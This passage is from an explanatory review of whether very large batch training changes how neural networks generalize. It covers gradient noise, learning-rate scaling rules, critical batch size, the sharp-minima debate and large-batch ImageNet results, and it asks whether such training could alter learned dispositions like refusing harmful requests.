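# Does very large batch training change how models generalize and what values they acquire?

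## What batch size controls in training

Batch size is the number of examples a neural network processes before each update of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers choose it before training starts, along with the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They choose large batches mainly for speed, because many chips can work on one batch in parallel. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) reports training an image classifier in one hour with batches of 8,192 images on 256 processors, compared with 29 hours for the same model with batches of 256 images on eight processors. Language models now train on much larger batches. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the batch grew in stages from about 1 million to 24 million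 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Each batch is a random sample of the training data, so each update contains some random error, and larger batches reduce that error. Since 2016, some researchers have argued that the error helps training find solutions that work better on new data. This kind of effect is called implicit regularization, which means that the training algorithm favors some solutions over others in a way that isn't part of the quantity it minimizes. If they are right, a developer who uses a larger batch to save time may also change what the model learns, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

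### Loss, gradient and update

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The loss on one example is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer, which is the correct label for an image classifier and the token that comes next for a language model. The overall loss L(w) is the average over all training examples, where w is the list of all the model's weights.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so moving every weight a little way against its slope lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data before every update would be accurate and very slow. At the other extreme, a single example gives a fast but erratic gradient. He, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, present the standard method as a compromise between the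 two. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes one step:

w_new = w − η × (average gradient over the B examples)

Here η is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the gradient over all the data on average, but two batches drawn at the same point in training would give somewhat different gradients. Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data.

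The noise in a batch's average gradient shrinks as the batch size B grows. If the slope for one weight has variance σ² from example to example, the sum of B independent slopes has variance Bσ², because variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by B to get the average divides the variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the same result for all weights at once as Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks more slowly. Increasing the batch from 256 images to 8,192 cuts the variance by a factor of 32 but the typical size of the noise by a factor of only about 5.7.

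The formula assumes independent draws. If the batch is drawn without replacement from a dataset of D examples, the variance is proportional to 1/B − 1/D instead, and it reaches zero when the batch is the entire dataset.

### Noise, updates and learning rate change together

If a developer increases the batch size B while keeping the amount of data fixed, each gradient is less noisy, but there are fewer updates because each one uses more data. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens each, which allows about 13,000 updates with batches of 128,000 tokens but only about 800 with batches of 2 million. Developers usually compensate by raising the learning rate, so that each update changes the model more.

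A difference between a small-batch model and a large-batch model can therefore come from the noise, the number of updates or the learning rate, and an experiment has to separate these effects. Holding the number of updates fixed does not help much, because a run with a batch four times as large then sees four times as much data, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. Holding the learning rate fixed can make training less efficient. When Li and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems and doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same score.

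The learning rate also affects the noise, because it multiplies the random part of each gradient along with the useful part. A stretch of training that uses N examples contains N/B updates. If the stretch is short enough that the gradient G hardly changes, these updates together move a weight by N × (η/B) × G on average and add random scatter with variance N × (η/B)² × σ². Batch size and learning rate enter both expressions only through the ratio η/B. For SGD, doubling both therefore leaves the progress and scatter per example about the same. Doubling only the batch size halves the ratio, as does halving only the learning rate.

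### The linear and square-root rules

The linear scaling rule for SGD keeps η/B constant, so when the batch size grows by a factor of k, the learning rate does too. Goyal and colleagues justify the rule by comparing k small updates with one large update on the same examples. If the gradient barely changes during the k small updates, one large update with k times the learning rate ends at nearly the same weights.

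The condition fails early in training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues addressed this with warmup, gradually increasing the learning rate over the first five passes through the data. The condition also fails when k is too large. In their experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy held steady up to batches of about 8,000 images and then degraded rapidly.

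Many models, including language models, are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This division changes how the learning rate should scale with batch size. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derive a square-root rule, in which the learning rate is multiplied by √k when the batch size grows by a factor of k.

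In a simplified version of their argument, let s be the typical size of the noise in a batch gradient, which is proportional to 1/√B. When noise is much larger than signal, Adam in effect divides each gradient by s. After n updates, the weight has moved by about n × η × G/s, with random scatter of variance n × η². With a fixed amount of data, n is proportional to 1/B, so the scatter stays the same only if η grows as √B. The average movement then also stays the same, because n, η and 1/s scale as 1/B, √B and √B, which cancel.

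This result depends on using the full rule, which also shortens Adam's running averages and rescales a small constant in its denominator. Developers often omit these two steps. The derivation also assumes that noise dominates the signal. Malladi and colleagues show that their approximation cannot exist when the noise is small compared with the gradient, so the derivation no longer justifies the rule at very large batch sizes, where developers might most want a scaling rule.

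Measurements agree with the rule only approximately. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam grew as a power of B between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off. Tao and colleagues settled on a power of 0.53. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports 0.558 for language models with batches between 256,000 and 2 million tokens. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the batch grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens during training and raising the learning rate brought no benefit. The paper's explanation is that the higher rate put back the noise that the larger batch had removed.

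Dang and colleagues tested more than 200 candidate scaling rules for a newer optimizer, Muon, and found that the best one differed between language modelling and image classification. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that this is because the best learning rate scales almost linearly with batch size in directions where the loss curves strongly relative to the noise, but as the square root in other directions, so a single learning rate cannot follow both. An experimenter who applies either rule without further tuning has therefore not ruled out the learning rate as the cause of any difference they find.

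### The critical batch size

Once a batch gradient is almost free of noise, doubling the batch produces nearly the same update at twice the cost. McCandlish and colleagues worked out where this happens. They approximated the loss around the current weights by a quadratic function and calculated how much a single update can lower it, given the best learning rate for that batch size:

progress = (progress with a noise-free gradient) / (1 + B_noise/B)

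B_noise measures the noise relative to the signal. Matching one noise-free update therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B ordinary updates. Each of those uses B examples, so the total is B + B_noise examples. Averaged over a training run that stops at a chosen loss, this gives two formulas:

S/S_min = 1 + B_crit/B

E/E_min = 1 + B/B_crit

A training run needs S update steps and E examples to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that loss, with an enormous batch, and E_min is the fewest examples, with a tiny batch. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

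Suppose that B_crit is 2 million tokens and a developer trains with batches of 8 million. Training then needs 1 + 2/8 = 1.25 times the minimum steps and 1 + 8/2 = 5 times the minimum data. The same arithmetic for other batch sizes shows how the exchange worsens:

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Data, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 5 | 1.25 |
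| 2 million | 2 | 2 |
| 8 million | 1.25 | 5 |
| 32 million | 1.06 | 17 |

Going from 8 million to 32 million tokens saves 15% of the steps and more than triples the data.

These formulas compare runs that reach the same loss. Developers more often fix the amount of training data, and then a batch far above the critical size leaves the model with a higher final loss. Any odd behaviour in such a model may simply result from too little training.

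Researchers also define the critical batch size differently. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenGNS* that the original definition allows efficiency to fall to 50%, while a later one limits the overhead to 20%. By the formula above, a run already needs 20% more than the minimum data at one fifth of B_crit, so two published figures for the same model could differ about fivefold because of the definitions alone. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size also typically grows by a factor of ten or more during a run as the loss falls.

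### The gradient noise scale

Measuring B_crit directly takes many training runs at many batch sizes. The gradient noise scale is an estimate of it that needs only one run. In its simple form it is

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

The numerator adds up the variances of all components of a single example's gradient, and the denominator is the squared length of the true gradient. When B equals B_simple, the noise in the batch gradient is as large as the true gradient. The full version, the B_noise of the progress formula, is tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), where the matrix H describes how the loss curves in each direction. It reduces to the simple form if the curvature is equal in all directions, which McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic. The simple form is useful because it takes little extra computation to measure in parallel training. Each chip already computes a gradient on its share of the batch before the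 system averages them, and comparing the lengths of the gradients before and after averaging gives both parts of the ratio.

The noise scale gives only a rough estimate of the critical batch size. Across tasks from small image models to the video game Dota 2, the critical batch size ranged from about 20 to millions, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. Aach and colleagues checked the estimate on 433 training runs and found it too low for language models and image generators and too high for image classifiers, which is a reason to treat the two as separate quantities.

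The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. In one test, McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) by a factor of 16 during training by lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batch, or both. The noise scale rose about 16-fold in every case and returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Aach and colleagues found that language-model runs with batches from about 130,000 to 2 million tokens had closely matching noise-scale curves once each run had a suitable learning rate. A well-tuned large-batch run may therefore differ less from a small-batch run than the batch sizes alone suggest.

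### Why low loss leaves behaviour open

The theory described so far concerns training speed. McCandlish and colleagues state that it has no bearing on generalization, meaning performance on new data. The theory therefore does not rule out a generalization gap, where a model trained with large batches has lower test accuracy than one trained with small batches, despite similar training accuracy.

Such a gap is possible because many different rules can fit the same training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have succeeded by recognizing shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or checking position, and it learned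 to check position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

Position was a shortcut feature here, which is an easily learned feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. This is an example of out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what a model does on inputs from a different source than its training data.

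All three rules for stars and moons classify the training pictures correctly, so a low training loss doesn't determine which one the model learns. A different architecture would have made the position rule impossible, and more varied pictures would have made it useless. The training algorithm can also affect which rule the model learns, and batch size is one of its settings.

The same gap between loss and behaviour exists for what people loosely call a model's values. Experimenters can measure these as dispositions, which are stable tendencies in behaviour that appear in situations outside the training data. For example, a chat model's training examples might include refusals to explain how to make a poison. If the model also refuses when the request comes in another language or inside a story, it has a disposition to refuse harmful requests. Another model might have learned only to react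 to certain words, but have the same loss on the training examples. In reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues similarly count runs with different batch sizes as equivalent when their scores match, and accept that the models may have learned different ways of acting.

### From large batches to values

The case for expecting batch size to affect values is a chain of claims:

larger batch → less gradient noise → sharper solution → more shortcut features, or more fragile dispositions

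A solution is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move slightly, and flat if it does not. According to He and colleagues, the claim that large batches lead to sharp solutions, and that these generalize worse, comes from the 2016 experiments. The intuition is that noise keeps jolting the weights, which easily knocks them out of a narrow valley of the loss but not out of a wide one.

Each link can fail separately. A higher learning rate can restore much of the noise that a larger batch removes, so the first link depends on tuning. Whether less noise leads to greater sharpness is an empirical question. The link from sharpness to shortcuts is indirect, because sharpness measures sensitivity to changes in the weights, whereas shortcuts become visible when the inputs change. Sharpness is more relevant to fragile dispositions, because developers often train a finished model further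 on new material. This changes the weights and can make the model lose earlier abilities or tendencies, which is called forgetting. A disposition that survives only within a narrow range of weights would be among the first to be lost. Batch size can also matter independently of noise and sharpness, since a large-batch model has usually had fewer updates and may have learned less.

Few experiments vary the batch size and measure a model's dispositions directly. Most of the evidence covers a single step between batch size and dispositions, and much of it comes from image classifiers.

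## The 2016 experiments on large batches and sharp minima

Practitioners had noticed for years that networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, measured this drop in accuracy on six networks and proposed that it happens because large batches lead to sharp minima and sharp minima generalize poorly. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss.

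### Six networks at two batch sizes

Two of the networks were fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The other four were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The training data were 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), about 721,000 samples of recorded speech (TIMIT), and two sets of 50,000 small colour photographs, one sorted into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) and the other into 100 (CIFAR-100).

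Keskar and colleagues trained each network with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of one tenth of the training set, which came to 5,000 images for the photographs. They used Adam for both and ran each setup from five random starting points. They trained without a time limit until the loss stopped improving. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had fitted their training data. The sharpness scores in the last two columns come from a measure explained below.

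| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
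| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

The large batch did worse on all six. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only 0.22 percentage points, but this raised the share of wrong answers by about a tenth, from 1.97% to 2.19%. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the gap. When a network overfits, its test accuracy peaks and then declines as it memorizes quirks of the training data. Keskar and colleagues saw no such decline, so stopping the large-batch runs earlier would not have helped.

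### How Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness

The sharpness score answers a simple question: how far can the loss rise if every weight moves a little? Around a solution x with training loss f(x), Keskar and colleagues drew a box in which each weight x_i may move up or down by at most ε(|x_i| + 1), with ε set to 0.001. They searched the box for the highest loss and computed

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − f(x)) / (1 + f(x))

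For the shallow CIFAR-10 network, the large-batch score of 707.23 means that changes of about a thousandth per weight can raise the loss by about 7. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. Changes of the same size to the small-batch solution can raise its loss by about 0.3. The search for the largest rise stopped after ten iterations, so the scores probably understate it.

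A single unusually steep direction could produce such a score, so Keskar and colleagues repeated the search within 100 random directions. The gap remained. For the same network, the large-batch solution scored 137.25 and the small-batch solution 2.18. Sampling around the large-batch solutions showed that the loss rises steeply in only about 5% of directions and stays fairly flat in the rest.

Large-batch solutions were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as small-batch ones, but this ratio is a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. The shallow CIFAR-100 network had the smallest ratio and lost 3.1 percentage points, while the deep CIFAR-10 network had a ratio above 100 and lost 2.0.

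To try to improve large-batch training, Keskar and colleagues retrained the convolutional networks on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored images. The large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-10 network then reached 90.26% test accuracy, against 89.82% for the small-batch version, and the large-batch version of the deep CIFAR-100 network was also more accurate. The large-batch solutions nevertheless stayed sharp, with sharpness scores of 469 and 271. Sharpness by this measure is therefore compatible with good test accuracy, at least when the data are varied enough.

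### Noise as the way out of sharp basins

Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise, which pushes the weights out of a narrow basin more easily than out of a wide one. A basin is the region around a minimum from which training without noise would reach that minimum. A small-batch run therefore moves between basins until it reaches a wide one, while a large-batch run has too little noise to leave the first one it enters.

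Several observations fit this account. Early in training, when the loss was still high, large-batch and small-batch runs had similar sharpness. As the loss fell, sharpness climbed quickly in the large-batch runs, while in the small-batch runs it stayed level and later declined. Small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times as far from their starting points as large-batch solutions did. When Keskar and colleagues varied the batch size more finely, test accuracy dropped markedly beyond about 500 images for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 samples for the speech network. This result fits the account less well, because most of the increase in sharpness had already occurred at smaller batch sizes.

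In the most direct test, a warm start, Keskar and colleagues trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 passes through the data and saved the weights after each pass. They then trained from each of the 100 saved points for another 100 passes with the large batch. Runs from the early points ended in sharp minima and had poor accuracy. Runs from later points ended in flatter minima and were more accurate, apparently because small-batch training had already reached a wide basin and large-batch training only had to descend into it.

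However, the warm start does not isolate the effect of noise. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but only 10 with batches of 5,000. Starting large-batch training later therefore gives the model many more updates beforehand as well as more exposure to noise, and either could have produced the improvement.

The learning rate also limits sharpness, even when the gradient has no noise. Suppose the loss near a minimum is hw²/2, where w is the weight's offset from the minimum and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is hw, so an update with learning rate η takes w to (1 − ηh)w. If h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before, and the weights cannot settle there.

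*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) separates the effect of batch noise from that of the learning rate by training at one learning rate with different batch sizes. That learning rate set the ceiling on curvature at 200. In a small fully connected network, the largest curvature settled at 207.8 with the whole dataset in each batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered it more, by about 71 from the full-batch value of 202. Noise did lead to flatter solutions, as Keskar and colleagues had proposed, but it reduced curvature by only between a twelfth and about a third, while the 2016 sharpness scores differed by factors of 9 to 220. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the 2016 experiments used a different measure of sharpness and trained with Adam, but they suggest that noise alone is unlikely to explain all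 of the 2016 difference.

### Why a flat minimum might generalize better

The mechanism explains at most how small batches reach flat minima. The reason to expect flat minima to generalize comes from an older argument by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their 1997 article *Flat Minima*. Their argument is based on description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down.

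Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If the network still works when the weight is off by 0.1 in either direction, we only need to specify which of ten intervals contains it, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the weight can be off by only 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals, and specifying one takes about 10 bits. The weights at a flat minimum can be imprecise, so they take fewer bits to describe. The principle of minimum description length favours such a minimum because a model that fits the data with few bits has little capacity left to record accidents of the training set.

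Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that minimizes the training error plus a penalty on this number of bits. In one test, networks learned to classify noisy points from only 200 examples. The best possible rule for this task errs 9.27% of the time. Over ten comparisons, ordinary training produced error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while the new algorithm's were at most 0.25 points above it. The algorithm had effectively switched off all but one of the hidden units.

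This is evidence that searching for short descriptions can help. It is only weak evidence about batch size, because the algorithm changed the loss function and in effect made the network smaller, and changing the batch size does neither.

### The same function at two sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most definitions of sharpness depend on which weights a network uses to compute its function, even when other weights would compute the same one. Many networks use rectified units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it cancels the change. Together, these changes alter the network's sharpness but not its output for any input, so its test accuracy stays the same.

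The smallest example has one hidden unit, with a weight w1 going in and a weight w2 coming out. For a positive input x, its output is w1 × w2 × x. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L = (w1 × w2 − 1)² / 2

Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 gives zero loss and computes the same function. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two such pairs. To find their sharpness, take the second derivatives of L at a point where w1 × w2 = 1. They form the matrix

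H = [ w2²  1 ; 1  w1² ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the flattest and steepest directions, are 0 and w1² + w2². The largest curvature is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 at the first point and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 at the second. A small step shows the difference directly. Raising w2 by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

Dinh and colleagues prove the general result that, in a network with rectified units, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. For any minimum that generalizes well, there is thus a sharper one that generalizes equally well. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not work either, because every minimum is then infinitely flat. The rescaling argument also applies to the 2016 sharpness score when the search includes all directions,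 but Dinh and colleagues could not extend it to the version with random directions.

In the two-weight example, rescaling the weights changes the curvature but not the description length. At (10, 0.1), w2 needs ten times the precision that it needs at (1, 1), but w1 needs only a tenth, so the total number of bits is the same. The totals can differ when the two layers have different numbers of weights, as they usually do.

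A defender of the 2016 results can reply that Dinh and colleagues show only that sharp equivalents exist. Training also has to reach them. In the example, let r be the error w1 × w2 minus the target, averaged over a batch. An update subtracts η × r × w2 from w1 and η × r × w1 from w2. Multiplying out gives

new (w1² − w2²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (w1² − w2²)

With very small steps and no noise, the difference between the squares stays almost constant. A network that starts with balanced weights therefore ends near (1, 1) and never comes close to (10, 0.1).

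Now suppose the targets vary randomly around 1, so r keeps fluctuating even at the bottom of the valley. If the learning rate is small enough for stable training, each update then shrinks the difference a little, and the weights drift towards (1, 1), the flattest point. The typical r² is proportional to 1/B, so a batch 100 times as large makes the drift per update about 100 times smaller. Noise produces flatness here, as Keskar and colleagues proposed, but the flatness doesn't affect test accuracy because every point in the valley gives the same function.

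Rescaling could also have affected the 2016 scores. All six networks used batch normalization, which divides each unit's input by its standard deviation over the batch. Doubling all the weights into a unit therefore leaves the network's output unchanged but cuts the curvature with respect to those weights by a factor of four. If small-batch runs end with larger weights, which is plausible because their weights move much further during training, they will look flatter for that reason alone. Dinh and colleagues make the same argument for a related technique, weight normalization, where it also applies to random directions.

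### Measuring sharpness in proportion to the weights

The remedy is to let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, call the result adaptive sharpness. Ordinary sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all changes to the weights whose total length is at most some radius ρ. Adaptive sharpness first divides the change in each weight by that weight's absolute value:

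adaptive sharpness = max of L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ for which the list δ_i/|w_i| has length at most ρ

Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten scales the permitted changes to each layer by the same factors. Those changes can still produce the same set of functions, so the largest rise in loss stays the same.

In the two-weight example, raising both weights by 10% takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). In both cases the product is 1.21 and the loss is 0.022. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for small changes, adaptive sharpness depends on the matrix H with each entry multiplied by the absolute values of its two weights. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), all four entries of the rescaled matrix equal 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2.

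The 2016 score partly corrects for the scale of the weights. Its box has half-width ε(|x_i| + 1), so a large weight can move roughly in proportion to its size, but a weight well below 1 can move by about ε however small it is. Kwon and colleagues treat the score as a special case of adaptive sharpness, while Andriushchenko and colleagues say that it only reduces the problem. The example supports Andriushchenko and colleagues. With ε = 0.001, the score is about nine times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), while plain curvature is 50 times as large.

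Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the correction matters in practice. They trained image classifiers with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and dropout (randomly switching off units). They then ranked the models by sharpness and by the difference between training and test performance. The rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness.

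Most of that improvement came from weight decay, where the score rose from −0.297 to 0.534, as one would expect of a setting that directly alters the scale of the weights. When only the batch size varied, ordinary sharpness already scored 0.667, and the adaptive version raised this to just 0.696. Dinh and colleagues' objection is mathematically correct, but rescaling does not seem to have created the association between batch size, sharpness and test performance.

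### Whether sharpness causes the gap

Sharpness and generalization could still be associated across batch sizes because batch size affects each of them separately. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) found the association again on two networks, where sharpness tracked the difference between training and test performance as batch size varied. This agrees with the 2016 experiments but leaves the question of cause open for the same reason. Balsubramani also compared optimizers, but in that comparison the plain curvature measures depend on the coordinates used for the weights, the weakness Dinh and colleagues had pointed out.

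There is also no general theoretical guarantee that flat solutions generalize. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied networks with two layers of weights and found that whether the flattest solutions generalize depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases, they proved that the flattest solutions generalize. In others, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so do algorithms that minimize sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions fail but the algorithms still find good ones, so something other than flatness must explain their success. These results concern new data from the same source as the training data. On data from different sources, Andriushchenko and colleagues found several cases in which sharper solutions did better.

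### Too few updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) offered a different explanation of the gap. They tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting point and found that the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size they tried. The weights therefore move more and more slowly, with each further unit of distance taking a constant multiple of the updates the previous one took. With the same number of passes through the data, a large-batch run makes far fewer updates and stops much closer to its start, so it would not reach wide minima if they lie far away.

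A flat loss curve doesn't prove that more updates would be useless. Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing to train at the initial high learning rate improved final accuracy even while accuracy on held-out data appeared to have levelled off. The benefit became visible only after they lowered the learning rate. Keskar and colleagues could therefore still have trained too little, even though they continued until the loss stopped improving.

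"Train longer, generalize better" compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network), using SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. It then added three changes to the large-batch runs, one after another.

The first was to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, about 5.7 in most cases. The random part of an update has variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so this restores the variance of a small-batch update.

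The second change, ghost batch normalization, addresses an effect of batch size that is separate from gradient averaging. Batch normalization computes the mean and spread of each unit's input over the batch, so the network's response to one image depends slightly on which other images are in the batch. This random influence almost vanishes in a large batch. Hoffer and colleagues restored it by splitting each large batch into groups of 128 and normalizing each group separately. The 2016 networks used ordinary batch normalization, so the loss of this influence may have contributed to their gap as well.

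The third change was to train the large-batch run until it had made as many updates as the small-batch run. This required 32 times as many passes through the data, or 16 times as many for the network with small batches of 256. The table shows accuracy on held-out images, with each change added to those on its left.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + ghost normalization | + longer training |
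|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

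The higher learning rate alone closed between 16% and 60% of the gap. Adding ghost batch normalization raised this to between 45% and 90%. With longer training, five of the six large-batch networks outperformed their small-batch versions, and the sixth came within 0.13 points.

Hoffer and colleagues conclude that large batches have no inherent problem with generalization and that the gap comes from the small number of updates. The claim about large batches is well supported for these networks, but the experiment can't establish that the number of updates causes the gap. The fully adapted runs matched the small-batch runs in both the number of updates and the scatter of each update, so they also regained all the accumulated noise that Keskar and colleagues had considered important.

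One of their side experiments even favours the noise explanation. Instead of raising the learning rate, they multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with an average of 1. This adds scatter without lengthening the average step, and it performed about as well as the higher learning rate. In the main comparison, too, the higher learning rate and ghost normalization recovered at least about half of the gap before the large-batch runs made any extra updates.

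The comparison is also uneven because the small-batch networks kept their original schedule, while the large-batch networks saw each image up to 32 times as often. Hoffer and colleagues themselves found that long training at a high learning rate keeps improving accuracy, so small-batch networks might have gained from extra passes too, and the gap could have reopened. The remedy also doesn't save computation, since 32 times as many passes require about 32 times as much of it.

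The dispute continued after 2017. In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) cite two reports that the gap persists even with unlimited training, though one is the 2016 paper itself. They also cite a finding that rescaling the learning rate stops working at very large batch sizes. They base their own explanation on the table of hidden-unit outputs for all the examples in a batch. As the batch grows, more of the patterns in this table become nearly redundant, which they argue makes good solutions harder to reach. But their calculations show the same trend in tables of random numbers, so part of it comes from the table's shape, and its correlation with batch size is weak evidence that it causes the gap.

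The effects of gradient noise and the number of updates are hard to separate as long as every run has some of both. Image classifiers have since matched the accuracy of SGD when trained on the entire dataset at every update, which removes gradient noise.

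## Image classifiers trained with the noise removed

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tested whether gradient noise still helps when the learning rate is well tuned and large-batch training runs for enough updates. Most of the tests used image classifiers.

### What tuning recovers

Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Every run made 90 passes through the data, which takes about 450,000 updates with batches of 256 but only about 14,000 with batches of 8,192. With the linear scaling rule and a gradual warmup, the large batch gave an error rate of 23.74% on held-out images, compared with 23.60% for the small one. This difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same setup.

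The learning rate made far more difference than the batch size. With batches of 8,192, the error was 26.22% under the square-root rule and 41.67% with the small-batch learning rate. The learning rate may also explain part of the 2016 gap, because Keskar and colleagues used the same one for both batch sizes.

Goyal and colleagues also compared errors on the training images. For batches of up to 8,192, the training curves nearly matched those of small batches after the warmup. With batches of 16,384 or more, the networks fitted even the training images less well, so their lower accuracy on new images came at least partly from poor optimization. Networks trained with batches of 8,192 were also as good a starting point as small-batch networks for learning to detect and outline objects in photographs, which suggests that they had learned similarly useful features.

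However, this experiment did not remove the noise, because the linear rule preserves the scatter per example. The match at 8,192 shows that a large batch can be harmless when a higher learning rate restores the noise. Later teams used even larger batches and more elaborate adjustments. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reached 74.9% accuracy with batches of about 32,000 images, roughly 1.4 percentage points below the result at 8,192.

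In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of dataset, network and optimizer, covering both images and text. They tuned each batch size separately instead of using scaling rules, usually trying 100 settings of the learning rate, momentum and, where they used one, the learning-rate schedule. They then recorded the fewest updates needed to reach a chosen error on held-out data. As the batch grew, this number at first halved with each doubling, then fell more slowly and finally levelled off, without ever rising.

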